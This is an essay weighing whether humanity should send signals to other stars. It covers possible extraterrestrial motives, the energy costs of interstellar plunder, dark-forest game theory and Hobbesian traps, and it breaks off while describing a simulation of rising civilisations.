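# What an advanced extraterrestrial civilisation might want from Earth, and whether to send it signals

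## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone who controls a large radio transmitter can send a message to a nearby star, and people have done so a number of times since the 1970s. Nobody has yet found an extraterrestrial civilisation, so nobody knows whether anyone will receive these messages. Whether it is wise to send more seems to depend on who might be listening and what, if anything, a civilisation far older and more capable than humanity would want from Earth. Michaud (2014), in *Seeking Contact*, calls the attempt a "species enterprise" because the senders are few but the consequences, good or bad, would affect everyone.

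### Listening and sending

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) means listening or looking for signs of technology beyond Earth without transmitting. The most comprehensive search so far, Breakthrough Listen, began in July 2015 with a ten-year commitment of 100 million dollars. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (Cowing, 2026) reports targeted surveys of thousands of nearby stars, and more than 1.2 million pointings since mid-2022 with the MeerKAT array in South Africa alone. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) notes that no search of any kind has yet made a definite detection. Astronomers call this absence the Great Silence.

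Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is the deliberate sending of signals to possible civilisations. Some writers call it active SETI. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) advises against that name because an "active SETI researcher" could also mean someone who is busy with SETI research. Early researchers did not treat searching for signals and sending them as separate activities. Frank Drake ran the first SETI experiment in 1960 and about fourteen years later helped to produce the Arecibo message, which *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I* (Williams, 2026) counts as the first true METI project.

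Listening and sending carry different risks. Listening reveals nothing, while sending a message may tell a stranger where Earth is, although how much a message adds to the radio noise that Earth already emits is in dispute. According to Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017), a committee of SETI researchers passed a resolution in October 2006 that allowed transmission without prior international consultation, and two of its prominent members resigned in protest. They were Michaud, a former American diplomat, and John Billingham, who had led NASA's search. Under the current code of conduct, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), searchers who confirm a signal should not reply until international consultations have taken place. A footnote sets METI aside as a "separate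 and distinct subject", so the code does not cover unprompted messages to civilisations that we have not detected.

### Who would hear, and how long an answer takes

Any civilisation that hears a signal from Earth is probably much older than human technology. Carl Sagan gave the simplest argument for this. Humans have had radio for about a century, on a planet 4.5 billion years old, and two civilisations that arose independently are unlikely to develop it in the same century. Any other civilisation is therefore either well behind humanity, and has no receivers, or well ahead. The ages of stars give this argument a little support. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 75 per cent of stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, and another that only 53 per cent of nearby, roughly Sun-like stars are. Sagan's argument holds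 even with the lower figure, because stars' ages differ by hundreds of millions of years in either direction.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) turned the intuition into a model in *Contact Inequality*. They assume that the lifetimes L of technological civilisations follow an exponential distribution with mean τ and density (1/τ)e^(−L/τ), so most die young and a few last very long. The longer a civilisation lasts, the more likely it is to exist at any given moment, so they weight the density by L. This gives (L/τ²)e^(−L/τ), whose mean is 2τ. They compare this to an old forest, where thousand-year-old trees might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever sprout but 10 per cent of those standing today. On this model, the civilisations humanity might detect are on average twice as old as civilisations in general. The value of τ is unknown, and the only evidence about it is that humanity has lasted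 this long. A detected civilisation is still more likely than not to be older than humanity, so long as τ could be as large as about 2.7 times humanity's present technological age. This is a modest requirement, since that figure is less than 300 years if humanity's technological age is counted from the first radio.

Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude. It assumes that a civilisation's risk of extinction is the same every year, and its conclusion would reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged. This second objection matters much less for METI, because a civilisation that has stopped emitting detectable signals can still receive them. A message sent to a civilisation's planet is still more likely to arrive while the civilisation exists if that civilisation is long-lived.

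Much the same applies to a qualification that *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) later added. The first civilisation that humanity detects may be unusually loud, and perhaps near its end, because astronomers tend to find unusual cases first. For example, about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are swollen giants, though fewer than 1 per cent of stars are in that state. In the paper's example, civilisations that are loud for a millionth of their lives (four days in ten thousand years) would dominate detections if they gave off about 1 per cent of their lifetime's energy in that time. This bias affects which civilisations humans detect, but a civilisation does not have to be loud to listen.

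A better objection is that an older civilisation need not be vastly more powerful. Corbet supposes that technology reaches a plateau, and points to signs of slowing on Earth, such as papers and patents that disrupt their fields less than they used to and a fall in American energy use per head since 1979. Some limit presumably exists, but a few decades on one planet are weak evidence of where it lies. Corbet's plateau still leaves room for civilisations much more advanced than present-day Earth, though it removes the assumption that they would have near-magical powers. Wright and colleagues discourage the word "advanced" because it echoes old rankings of human societies. It is safe only if it means a greater command of energy and matter, with no suggestion of greater wisdom.

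The speed of light limits how quickly two civilisations can exchange messages. A message to a star x light years away takes x years to arrive, and the reply takes at least x more. Luyten's Star, the target of a message in 2017, is about 12 light years away, so the round trip takes about 24 years. For a star 50 light years away, it takes 100 years, longer than almost any sender will live. At 1,000 light years, it takes 2,000 years, so a reply arriving about now would answer a question sent in the reign of the emperor Tiberius. The SETI League's *No Chance for a Dialog* describes such an exchange as a series of monologues between cultures rather than individuals.

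Because of the delay, a listener 50 light years away would also know about Earth for at least 50 years before anyone on Earth could find out, and could use that time to prepare whatever it liked. If it sent a ship at a tenth of the speed of light on the day the message arrived, the ship would reach Earth 550 years after the transmission. The people who sent the message would be long dead by then, so they would be in no personal danger from the ship, but they also could not correct a misunderstanding.

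### What they might want, and what might happen

The question of what an advanced extraterrestrial civilisation would want from Earth has five distinct answers. It might want Earth's resources, meaning anything it could gain by doing harm, which is predation. It might want to eliminate Earth in a pre-emptive strike because Earth could become a threat, even if it has no use for anything here. The best-known version of this answer is the dark forest argument, which holds that civilisations should hide and destroy any others they find. It might care about Earth's welfare and help at some sacrifice to itself, expecting nothing in return, which is altruism. It might want information and be willing to give something in exchange. Finally, it might want nothing from Earth.

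Each of these has supporters. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) holds that a benevolent civilisation near Earth is "highly probable", and that searching for one is a countermeasure against the dangers humanity creates for itself. John Gertz, a film producer who once chaired the board of the SETI Institute, told Nautilus that extraterrestrials might simply want to barter. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) allows for civilisations that are "neutral" about whether others exist and make little effort to be noticed, and for frightened ones that hide. Corbet thinks boredom is likely, because a civilisation that has already met several others at the same level of technology would find a younger one even duller.

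Knowing whether an extraterrestrial civilisation is kind or selfish is not enough to tell whether contact with it would help or harm humanity, as Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) show in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*. They first sort contact scenarios by their effect on humanity, as beneficial, neutral or harmful, and only then consider what the civilisation intended.

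The beneficial outcomes range from simply discovering that extraterrestrials exist, through conversation about mathematics and science, to practical help with disease or poverty. Contact is neutral if the extraterrestrials stay undetected, or if humanity notices them and finds them useless or a mild nuisance. Harm can be intended or unintended, and a civilisation's motives don't determine whether contact is good for humanity. Well-meaning visitors could bring a disease, or demoralise human society just by being present. Baum and colleagues also describe a "universalist" civilisation, which gives equal weight to the interests of everyone in the galaxy. It might destroy humanity on principle if it judged that humanity endangered others, or that Earth's resources could support more lives if others used them. A selfish civilisation that wanted to enlarge its own economy might make humanity a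 customer, and depending on its methods, humanity could end up better off. Even a failed attack could leave useful technology behind, though Baum and colleagues think this unlikely.

Their column of harmful scenarios is the longest, but they warn against reading anything into that because they did not try to estimate how probable each scenario is. They also point out that a civilisation may contain factions, as humanity does, and so may not have a single motive.

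In 2009, the astronomer and science-fiction writer David Brin placed possible motives on a line from predation to pure beneficence, with fair exchange in between. He argued that nature on Earth is mostly near the predatory end. Help given to strangers for nothing is rare, and his examples are a few apes and dolphins, the occasional dog and many recent humans. Reciprocity, or giving on condition of getting something back, is much more common among animals. Brin concluded that humanity should approach other civilisations as a cautious trader, because he expected information to be what they would exchange between stars.

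The line is useful for comparing how civilisations treat someone who has something to offer, but two of the five motives, fear and indifference, do not fit on it. A civilisation that strikes out of fear is no greedier than one that trades, and an indifferent civilisation has no attitude to Earth. The line also does not measure danger, since the universalists described by Baum and colleagues would be close to the beneficent end and could still be dangerous.

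### Games, payoffs and types

Several arguments about these motives use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A short primer in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and a rule that gives each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player.

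The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects, Alice and Bob, in separate cells. Each can keep silent or inform on the other. The table below uses the payoffs from *The Generalized Quantization Schemes for Games and its Application to Quantum Information* (2010), with Alice's first and Bob's second in each entry.

| | Bob keeps silent | Bob informs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
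| Alice informs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob keeps silent, Alice gets 3 for silence and 5 for informing. If Bob informs, she gets 0 for silence and 1 for informing. Informing is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him, so both inform and each gets 1. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. Whoever switched to silence would drop from 1 to 0. Yet each would have got 3 if both had kept silent. A promise made beforehand does not change the payoffs. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes this as a conflict between individual and collective rationality, and adds that real people often cooperate when, according to the theory, they should not.

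The dilemma depends entirely on the payoffs, which are how game theory represents the players' motives. Suppose Bob cares about Alice's result as much as his own, so his payoff in each cell is the sum of the two figures. If Alice keeps silent, he now gets 6 for silence and 5 for informing. If she informs, he gets 5 for silence and 2 for informing, so he keeps silent whatever she does.

Game theorists call a player's hidden kind its type, and a player who doesn't know another's type can only assign probabilities to the possibilities. Earth is in that position towards any listener, which might be a predator, an altruist, a trader or indifferent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a greeting would bring Earth a benefit of 10 if an altruist heard it and a harm of 1,000 if a predator did, and that no other type mattered. The expected benefit would then exceed the expected harm only if an altruist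 were more than a hundred times as likely as a predator to be listening. Vidal and colleagues mention such games of incomplete information in connection with METI. Game theory can also bear on who should transmit first. *Mutual detectability* (2020), which leaves the dangers aside, finds that civilisations on habitable planets of stars dimmer than the Sun have an incentive to transmit to Earth, while Earth has none to transmit to them.

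### What the arguments have to go on

Nobody has observed the motives of any extraterrestrial civilisation, so nobody can estimate those probabilities from data. Michaud says in *SETI* (Michaud and Cooper, 2011) that speculation about contact rests on "belief, preference, or analogies with ourselves", and he complains of two stock figures, the wise teacher and the conqueror. Douglas Vakoch, who founded an organisation to promote METI and disagrees with Michaud about transmitting, told Nautilus that the question resembles an ink blot test.

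Arguments about motive therefore have to start from physics, biology, economics or human history. Physics is the most reliable of these, since the speed of light and the energy needed to move a ship are presumably the same for everyone, but we can't use it to work out what anyone wants. We can use economics to work out what would be worth trading given the time and energy required, provided the other side weighs gains against losses. Biologists have only one family of living things to study, all of it from Earth. Human history covers only one species, and Michaud reads it as showing that civilisations are by nature neither hostile nor peaceful, and act according to the circumstances of the moment.

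## Predation, and harm done by indifference

The physicist Stephen Hawking drew a darker lesson from human history than Michaud does. In a 2010 television documentary, he imagined extraterrestrials who, "having used up all the resources from their home planet", roam the galaxy in massive ships and seize any planet they can reach. Leake (2010), in *Don’t talk to aliens, warns Stephen Hawking*, quotes him comparing an alien visit to Columbus’s landing in America, which "didn’t turn out very well for the Native Americans". Hawking thought trying to make contact was "a little too risky".

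The argument that extraterrestrials would prey on Earth has four premises: (1) they can reach Earth, or at least strike it; (2) Earth has something they want; (3) getting it from Earth takes them less effort than getting it elsewhere; and (4) nothing restrains them, whether conscience or fear of somebody stronger. Predation requires all four, so an objector only has to refute one, and most objectors dispute the third.

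### Reaching Earth, and hitting it

At the speed of the Voyager probes, a trip to the nearest star would take over 70,000 years, the security scholar George Michael writes in *Skeptic* (2011). Ships with antimatter engines or sails pushed by lasers could be faster without breaking known physics, Brin writes in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, but he doubts that any ship would exceed a fifth of the speed of light. Although Brin is a prominent critic of METI, he calls Hawking's scenario far-fetched and says that none of the main critics has ever treated invasion as a serious likelihood.

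Brin argues that a civilisation can do harm without invading. It could crash a simple rocket into Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed a one-tonne projectile would release about 100 megatons, twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and a million-tonne one would release roughly as much energy as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A probe already in the solar system could do similar damage by steering asteroids into Earth. Brin does not think any of this is likely, but offers it to refute the claim that a civilisation cannot do harm across interstellar distances.

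It does refute that claim, but it is of little use to a predator, which would gain nothing by smashing Earth and would probably ruin whatever it wanted. Destruction at long range suits a civilisation that only wants Earth gone, such as one that strikes out of fear. A predator might threaten destruction to extort something, but Earth would need to have something it wanted.

### What it costs to carry a kilogram

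A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. One kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10^7 metres per second, has 4.5 × 10^14 joules, about 125 gigawatt-hours. Humanity uses that much energy, from all sources, in around twenty seconds. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost some 6 million dollars, dozens of times the price of a kilogram of gold.

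This only gets the kilogram up to speed. If the ship brakes with its own engines, stopping takes as much energy again, so delivery takes at least 9 × 10^14 joules, not counting the outward trip. A rocket needs more, because it also has to accelerate the fuel it will burn later. One whose exhaust leaves at 5 per cent of the speed of light would have to set out with e^4, or about 55, kilograms for every kilogram that arrives. The table ignores the mass of the fuel and compares the minimum of 9 × 10^14 joules with the energy various cargoes could supply, or with the energy needed to move them around at home.

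| One kilogram of | Energy involved | Interstellar delivery costs |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, burned | 4.5 × 10^7 joules | 20 million times as much |
| Meat, eaten | about 10^7 joules | 90 million times as much |
| Hydrogen, fused completely into helium | 6.3 × 10^14 joules | 1.4 times as much |
| Water or metal, moved at 10 km/s within one planetary system and stopped | 10^8 joules | 9 million times as much |

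Delivering even a perfect fusion fuel would therefore take more energy than the fuel could release, and hydrogen is the most common element in the universe anyway. Michael makes the same argument about minerals, which a civilisation could presumably find in its own system or a nearby one, on planets without "restive denizens". Water isn't scarce either, since Jupiter's moon Europa probably has more of it than Earth. The energy that binds atomic nuclei is around 8 × 10^14 joules per kilogram, slightly less than the energy needed for delivery, so a civilisation that handled such energies efficiently could make rare elements at home from common ones.

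The figures depend heavily on speed. At Voyager's 17 kilometres per second, a kilogram carries only about 40 kilowatt-hours, but the cargo takes tens of thousands of years to arrive. Some civilisations might have enough energy for much faster transport. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they command: all that is available on their planet at the first level, the whole output of their star at the second, and that of a galaxy at the third. A civilisation at the second level could launch a million tonnes at a tenth of the speed of light with about a thousandth of a second of its star's output. It would have ample energy to take resources from Earth, but could obtain far more by using that energy at home.

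This objection only partly applies to Hawking's nomads, because they have no home to send anything back to. They would still have to choose where to stop. A fleet that runs on fusion needs hydrogen, and Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and has more than 300 times the mass of Earth. Asteroids contain metal that can be lifted off against very little gravity. Earth is comparatively difficult to mine even if its inhabitants don't resist, and the nomads would pass many systems that have no inhabitants.

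Jill Tarter, the former director of SETI research at the SETI Institute, argues in Universe Today's *Aliens Don't Want To Eat Us, Says Former SETI Director* that anyone able to visit Earth would have good enough technology that they wouldn't need slaves, food or other planets. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, similarly says that an intelligence able to come here and vaporise the oceans could fix its large-scale problems locally with less effort. These arguments are persuasive if a civilisation's needs are fixed, but less so if its wants grow with its power, as human wants have so far.

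### What only Earth has

Earth is the only source of a few things, including its living things, so for these the third premise holds whatever the transport costs. Living things are a poor prospect as food, both because they would have to be transported and because a visitor might not be able to eat them. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, come in mirror-image forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. In *Interstellar Predation*, Cockell and Lee (2002) expect intelligent species to be predators, but say that a visitor's ability to eat life from Earth would depend on its own handedness, whether it needed the same molecules, and whether Earth's were poisonous to it. The genes and molecules that evolved here might interest a chemist anywhere, but a chemist would need only a sample, which a probe could collect without anybody noticing.

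People are equally hard to get elsewhere. A civilisation with starships would presumably have machines for labour, but Baum and colleagues suggest it might want to convert humans to a religion or keep them for entertainment. They quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who told Carl Sagan that people keep seals and sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses, and that humans too may have some talent they are unaware of. Nobody can rule this out, because it requires only that some civilisation has an odd taste and knows what humans are like.

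That leaves Earth as a place to live. Stars die, so a civilisation that lasts long enough has to move, and Michael notes that planets with liquid water and a suitable atmosphere may be extremely rare. Settlers would use Earth's resources here, so they would not need to ship them home. But Michael argues that a very advanced civilisation would find it easier to make a nearer planet habitable. Brin observes that the comets at the edges of planetary systems offer more living space than the surfaces of all the galaxy's Earth-like worlds. A planet with its own microbes might also be a worse home than a lifeless one, as in *The War of the Worlds*, where Earth's microbes kill the invaders.

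But a civilisation could take Earth's resources without singling Earth out. Baum and colleagues describe a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it can sustain and consumes what it finds along its frontier. It would probably take all of Earth's resources, and destroy humanity if humanity got in the way. The calculation of transport costs does not refute this version of the predation argument, but the argument depends on a civilisation that spreads without limit and uses everything it reaches.

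### What human conquest can show

The geographer Jared Diamond, who has written about encounters between human societies, used the analogy with conquest before Hawking did. He compared the Arecibo message to an Inca emperor describing his riches to gold-hungry Spaniards. The analogy does at least support the conclusion that when two societies of very unequal power meet, the stronger decides what happens next. The weaker has often lost its land, its freedom or its existence, and its good intentions have not prevented this.

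The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a poor guide to what extraterrestrials might want. Michael points out that the Spaniards wanted gold and land, which were scarce for both sides and existed, as far as either knew, only on Earth. They crossed the ocean in weeks under sail and could ship silver home at a profit. By the standards of interstellar contact, their technology was barely ahead of that of the people they conquered. Diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity caused most of the deaths, and they spread because both populations belonged to one species.

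Diamond also mentions chimpanzees and gorillas, which are a better analogy if the aliens are far more capable than us. People have eaten them, caged them and experimented on them. But humans share a planet with these apes, so using them takes little effort, and much of the harm they suffer today comes from people clearing forests for other reasons.

*Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) estimates how likely humanity would be to invade an inhabited planet if it could, and assumes that other civilisations resemble ours. Caballero took each country's share of the world's invasions over roughly the last century, weighted it by the country's share of military strength, and averaged the results over all countries. This gives a probability of about 0.028 per cent. Invasions have become rarer, and if the decline continues, the probability would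 fall to about 0.0014 per cent by the time growing energy use brings humanity to the first level of the Kardashev scale, when Caballero expects travel to nearby stars to become possible.

Caballero multiplied this by 15,785, the Italian SETI scientist Claudio Maccone's estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 malicious civilisations capable of interstellar travel. The four in Vice's headline, *There Are 4 ‘Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations’ in Milky Way, Researcher Estimates*, comes from using 0.028 per cent instead, which gives 4.42. Caballero told Vice that he had left that number out of the paper, partly because civilisations at humanity's present level could not reach anyone. He put the chance that a message to a given planet would lead to an invasion at 5.52 × 10^-8 per cent, which he describes as two orders of magnitude below the chance of a planet-killing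 asteroid.

The method does not measure how likely a country is to invade. It uses each country's share of invasions, so the result would stay the same if every country had invaded twice as often. A world of two equally strong and equally aggressive countries would score 25 per cent, and a world of two hundred such countries 0.0025 per cent, however many wars they had fought. The comparison with asteroids sets a chance per message against a chance per year, so it is meaningless without the number of messages Earth sends each year. Caballero also makes an arithmetic error. His inputs give 5.5 × 10^-10 per cent, a hundredth of the figure he prints.

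The estimate would remain unreliable even if these faults were corrected, because its main assumption is that other civilisations behave like human states. Caballero concedes that nobody knows the minds of extraterrestrials, and says he mainly wanted to start a discussion. In a reply, *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* (2022), Taylor objects that the hypotheses are questionable and that the method leaves out important parameters. Caballero's journal version (2025) adds a second argument, that a civilisation with a very high IQ should pose a negligible threat because more intelligent humans tend to be less aggressive. This applies a correlation among individual humans to entire societies of another species, far outside the range in which anyone has measured it.

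### Whether intelligence comes from hunting

The fourth premise, that nothing restrains the extraterrestrials, is often based on a biological argument. In this argument, a hunter has to outwit its prey, so intelligence should arise mostly in predators, and any civilisation would inherit a predator's temperament. Michael cites the physicist Michio Kaku and the writer Gregg Easterbrook for versions of this view. Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* gives the usual example, that a lion has to be smarter than a grazing antelope.

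Evidence from mammals only partly supports the claim. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* (2025) treats the long contest between predators and prey as a likely major cause of growing mammal brains, but that contest puts pressure on prey as well as predators. In *Why big brains?* (2021), a comparison of carnivores and primates, larger home ranges go with larger volumes in some brain regions in both groups. However, carnivores with more varied diets tend to have smaller brains, and the paper warns against treating carnivores as a model for other orders such as primates. Elephants and parrots are intelligent but do not live by hunting. Many biologists think that living in complicated social groups contributed more to the evolution of intelligence than catching food did.

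Even if the claim is true, a species descended from hunters need not treat strangers as prey, since hunting is a way of getting food and a civilisation has other ways. The Air & Space column argues that a technological society cannot be too aggressive, because it has to pass knowledge between generations and tolerate outsiders. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, in Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), sees more danger in a species that evolved in competition with another intelligent species. It might be automatically hostile to all others and regard peace with them as insane. The economist Robin Hanson replies in Cato Unbound's *Adapted Aliens* (2014) that ancestral habits might still matter in a civilisation a thousand years ahead of humanity. But he thinks a lead of a million years or more is far more likely, and by then the civilisation would have adapted to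 quite different conditions. His argument weakens the case for inherited gentleness as much as the case for inherited aggression.

Sagan argued that the civilisations that last are peaceful, because quarrelsome ones destroy themselves or provoke someone stronger. Brin replied that even if this is true, peaceful creatures can still expand. Rabbits are unaggressive but very expansionist, and within any species the few who colonise new worlds will leave the most descendants.

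### Harm as a side effect

In Kaku's view, the main danger is that humanity might be in the way of a civilisation that has no hostility towards it. In his best-known comparison, people building a highway pave over an anthill, although they have nothing against the ants and want nothing from them.

If Earth has nothing worth plundering, a predatory civilisation will leave it alone, but an indifferent one could still harm it by accident. Accidental harm requires only that a civilisation does something big enough nearby and does not value humanity enough to work around it. Having nothing worth taking may even increase this risk, because few people take trouble over something they consider worthless.

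The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced society could meet its energy needs by surrounding a star with light collectors. If a civilisation did this to the Sun, Earth would freeze in the shadow, though nobody had attacked it. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the builders could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy. Even slight concern for humanity would be enough for them to do so, but they would have no reason to if they were wholly indifferent.

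Baum and colleagues list other accidents. Visitors might crush people during an unrelated manoeuvre, or bring a species that overruns Earth's ecosystems. A germ that evolved elsewhere might be unable to use humans as hosts, or it might meet no resistance at all, and it could do great damage even if it attacked only crops. These accidents require someone or something to come here, but others could start far away, such as self-replicating probes that run out of control, an artificial intelligence that escapes its makers, or a physics experiment that makes part of the galaxy uninhabitable. In those cases the civilisation might be benevolent and never learn that Earth had existed.

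### Whether they would need a signal

An expanding civilisation would eventually reach Earth without a message, though a message might bring it here sooner if it can change its route. Brin cites calculations in which probes that build copies of themselves at each stop reach every star in the galaxy within about three million years, a short time compared with the age of the stars. A civilisation that hunts for living planets would have little need of a message either, since the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has marked it as a candidate for more than a billion years.

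A signal matters more to a predator that wants humans themselves or something they have made. Such a predator has to learn that humans exist, and if it sends ships only to chosen targets, a message could make Earth one of them. This is the one kind of predation that not transmitting might clearly prevent. It is a narrow kind, because the civilisation must want something that only humans can supply, must be willing to commit the resources for the journey, and must not have noticed humans already.

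A message could help protect humanity from an indifferent civilisation. Baum and colleagues point out that people have sometimes wiped out a species before they knew it existed. A civilisation planning a large building project that would destroy Earth might spare the planet if it learned from a message that someone lived here. It would have to recognise the signal as a message and care at least slightly about whoever sent it.

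## Attack out of fear

A civilisation that wants nothing from Earth might still destroy it for fear of what humanity could later do. The cost of carrying cargo between stars would not prevent such a pre-emptive strike, because the attacker would have nothing to carry home. It also would not mind ruining the planet, so it could use the sort of projectile that Brin describes without coming here.

### Liu Cixin's argument

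The best-known case for expecting such attacks comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In it, an astrophysicist gives a sociologist two axioms for working out how civilisations treat each other. According to Fiction Unbound's *The Dark Forest*, one is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the other is that civilisations keep expanding while the total amount of matter stays the same. She also tells him to consider "chains of suspicion" and the "technological explosion". He eventually concludes that the universe is like a forest at night, full of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot anyone they find.

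The argument starts from the premise that a civilisation prefers any future in which it survives to any in which it does not. Lane supports this in *Self-Preservation and Information* by arguing that self-preservation is a means to whatever else a civilisation wants. Resources are finite, so growing civilisations will eventually compete. They cannot verify each other's intentions, because a hostile civilisation can send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. Even if civilisation A is peaceful and believes that civilisation B is too, A may still worry that B doubts A. Technology can also advance suddenly, so a civilisation that is harmless when first seen may be deadly by the time the next news of it arrives.

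*Dark Forest Theory* (Changkun Ou, 2026) rebuilds the argument mathematically and shows that two civilisations can satisfy both axioms and still live in peace. They might be able to check each other's intentions, for example, or a third power might punish aggressors, or attacks might nearly always fail. Suspicion and sudden leaps in technology rule out some of these cases, but the argument also requires that aggressors go unpunished and that attacks usually succeed. The mathematics does not depend on the axiom about finite resources, which only makes hostility more plausible.

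Liu's sociologist concludes that a civilisation should hide and that it should strike whoever it finds. Ou finds much better support for hiding than for striking. A civilisation has reason to hide if some others are hostile, if broadcasting makes it easier to find, and if extinction is bad enough to outweigh the possible benefits of contact. The case for striking depends on a game between two civilisations that have already found each other.

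### The two-player game

Suppose civilisations A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or strike. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | −100, 9 |
| A strikes | 9, −100 | −50, −50 |

Neither side gains by striking a peaceful neighbour, since A gets 10 for leaving it alone and 9 for striking. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does best by informing on a silent partner. Here both sides hold back if each is sure that the other will, but both strike if each expects a strike, because striking then gets −50 and holding back gets −100. The game therefore has two equilibria, peace and war, and both sides prefer peace.

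Let p be the probability that B holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) to A, which is 110p − 100. Striking is worth 9p − 50(1 − p), which is 59p − 50. Holding back is better only if p is more than 50/51, so A has to be more than about 98 per cent sure that B will hold back.

The threshold is this high because holding back against an attacker leaves A 50 worse off than striking would, while striking a peaceful neighbour leaves A only 1 worse off than holding back. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to strike or hold back. At even odds, holding back is worth −45 and striking −20.5, so war is the risk-dominant equilibrium even though peace is better for both. Peace would become risk-dominant if it were worth more than 59 to each side instead of 10,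 with the other payoffs unchanged.

A Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, is a situation in which two parties who both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will. Very few real aggressors are enough to start one. Suppose that 3 per cent of civilisations attack anyone they find, and that the other 97 per cent want peace but hold back only if they are at least 98 per cent sure that a stranger will not attack. The peaceful civilisations can be at most 97 per cent sure, so they all attack too.

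If only 1 per cent of civilisations are aggressors, fear need not drive the rest to attack. A peaceful civilisation can be 99 per cent sure that a stranger won't attack it, as long as the other peaceful civilisations hold back, and they have the same reason to do so. Liu's chain of suspicion suggests that any doubt, however small, will grow into a certainty of attack. The first version of Ou's essay made the same claim, but a revision in September 2026 withdrew it. For every doubt to grow this way, some civilisations would have to strike at almost no doubt, others at slightly more, and so on up the scale. If all civilisations have about the same threshold, either the initial doubt exceeds it and everyone strikes, or it does not and the chain stops at once.

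The example also assumes that A's loss from B's strike falls from 100 to 50 if A strikes too. This is reasonable if A's strike can destroy B's weapons before B uses them, but not if both strikes are already on their way, because neither would stop the other. Each side would then lose 100 if both struck, and A would do better to hold back if there were any chance that B would. A first strike therefore protects A only if B has not fired yet but is going to.

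Ou's model makes the same assumption, and it shows how much the decision to strike first depends on the weapon's reliability. If a strike requires few resources and succeeds with probability q, striking first is better when the chance that the other side will strike is more than 1 − q. This threshold is 2 per cent, the same as in the example, for a weapon that works 98 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent for one that works 70 per cent of the time.

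### Whether talking would help

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that civilisations in different planetary systems could not talk to each other as two fearful countries can, because they would never understand each other. They rely on the view that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context. A traveller can learn a completely unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do when they speak. An interstellar message arrives without any context, and the reply to a question takes decades or centuries. They conclude that exchanging signals alone cannot produce meaningful communication, and that two civilisations with no way to reassure each other could fall into a Hobbesian trap and destroy each other.

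Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe their game theory as informal. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a mathematical paper that also compares sixteen treatments of whether to strike first, Dam (2026) points out that their game is about the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. War is the risk-dominant equilibrium of that game, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis apply the result to first contact by a verbal argument. They write that "our risk dominant strategy is to attack first", but add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity ought to do so.

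Translation probably matters less than they suggest, because a listener who received a perfect translation of "we come in peace" would be about as worried as before. American and Soviet leaders understood each other's words well enough, but each side still had reason to doubt them, since a government planning an attack would promise peace too. The superpowers also never fought each other, even though war was risk-dominant in the game.

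A civilisation might show goodwill better by doing something that an aggressor would not. In Ou's account, such a costly signal proves goodwill if a peaceful sender loses no more by sending it than it gains from being trusted, while a hostile sender would lose at least as much as it gained. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), which models two groups in a game like the one above, finds that costly messages can prevent needless wars, though they can also prolong a stalemate once violence has begun. On Earth, a country can destroy some of its missiles while foreign inspectors watch. It is hard to think of an equivalent that somebody could check from 50 light years away.

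### A simulation of rising civilisations

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulate civilisations that decide for themselves whether to attack. Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The higher the level, the farther the civilisation can see and shoot. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation attacks, makes itself harder to see, or does nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds and sends the victim back to the start of its development. The victim loses 1 point, and the attacker may lose a separate amount, which mainly represents moral reluctance.

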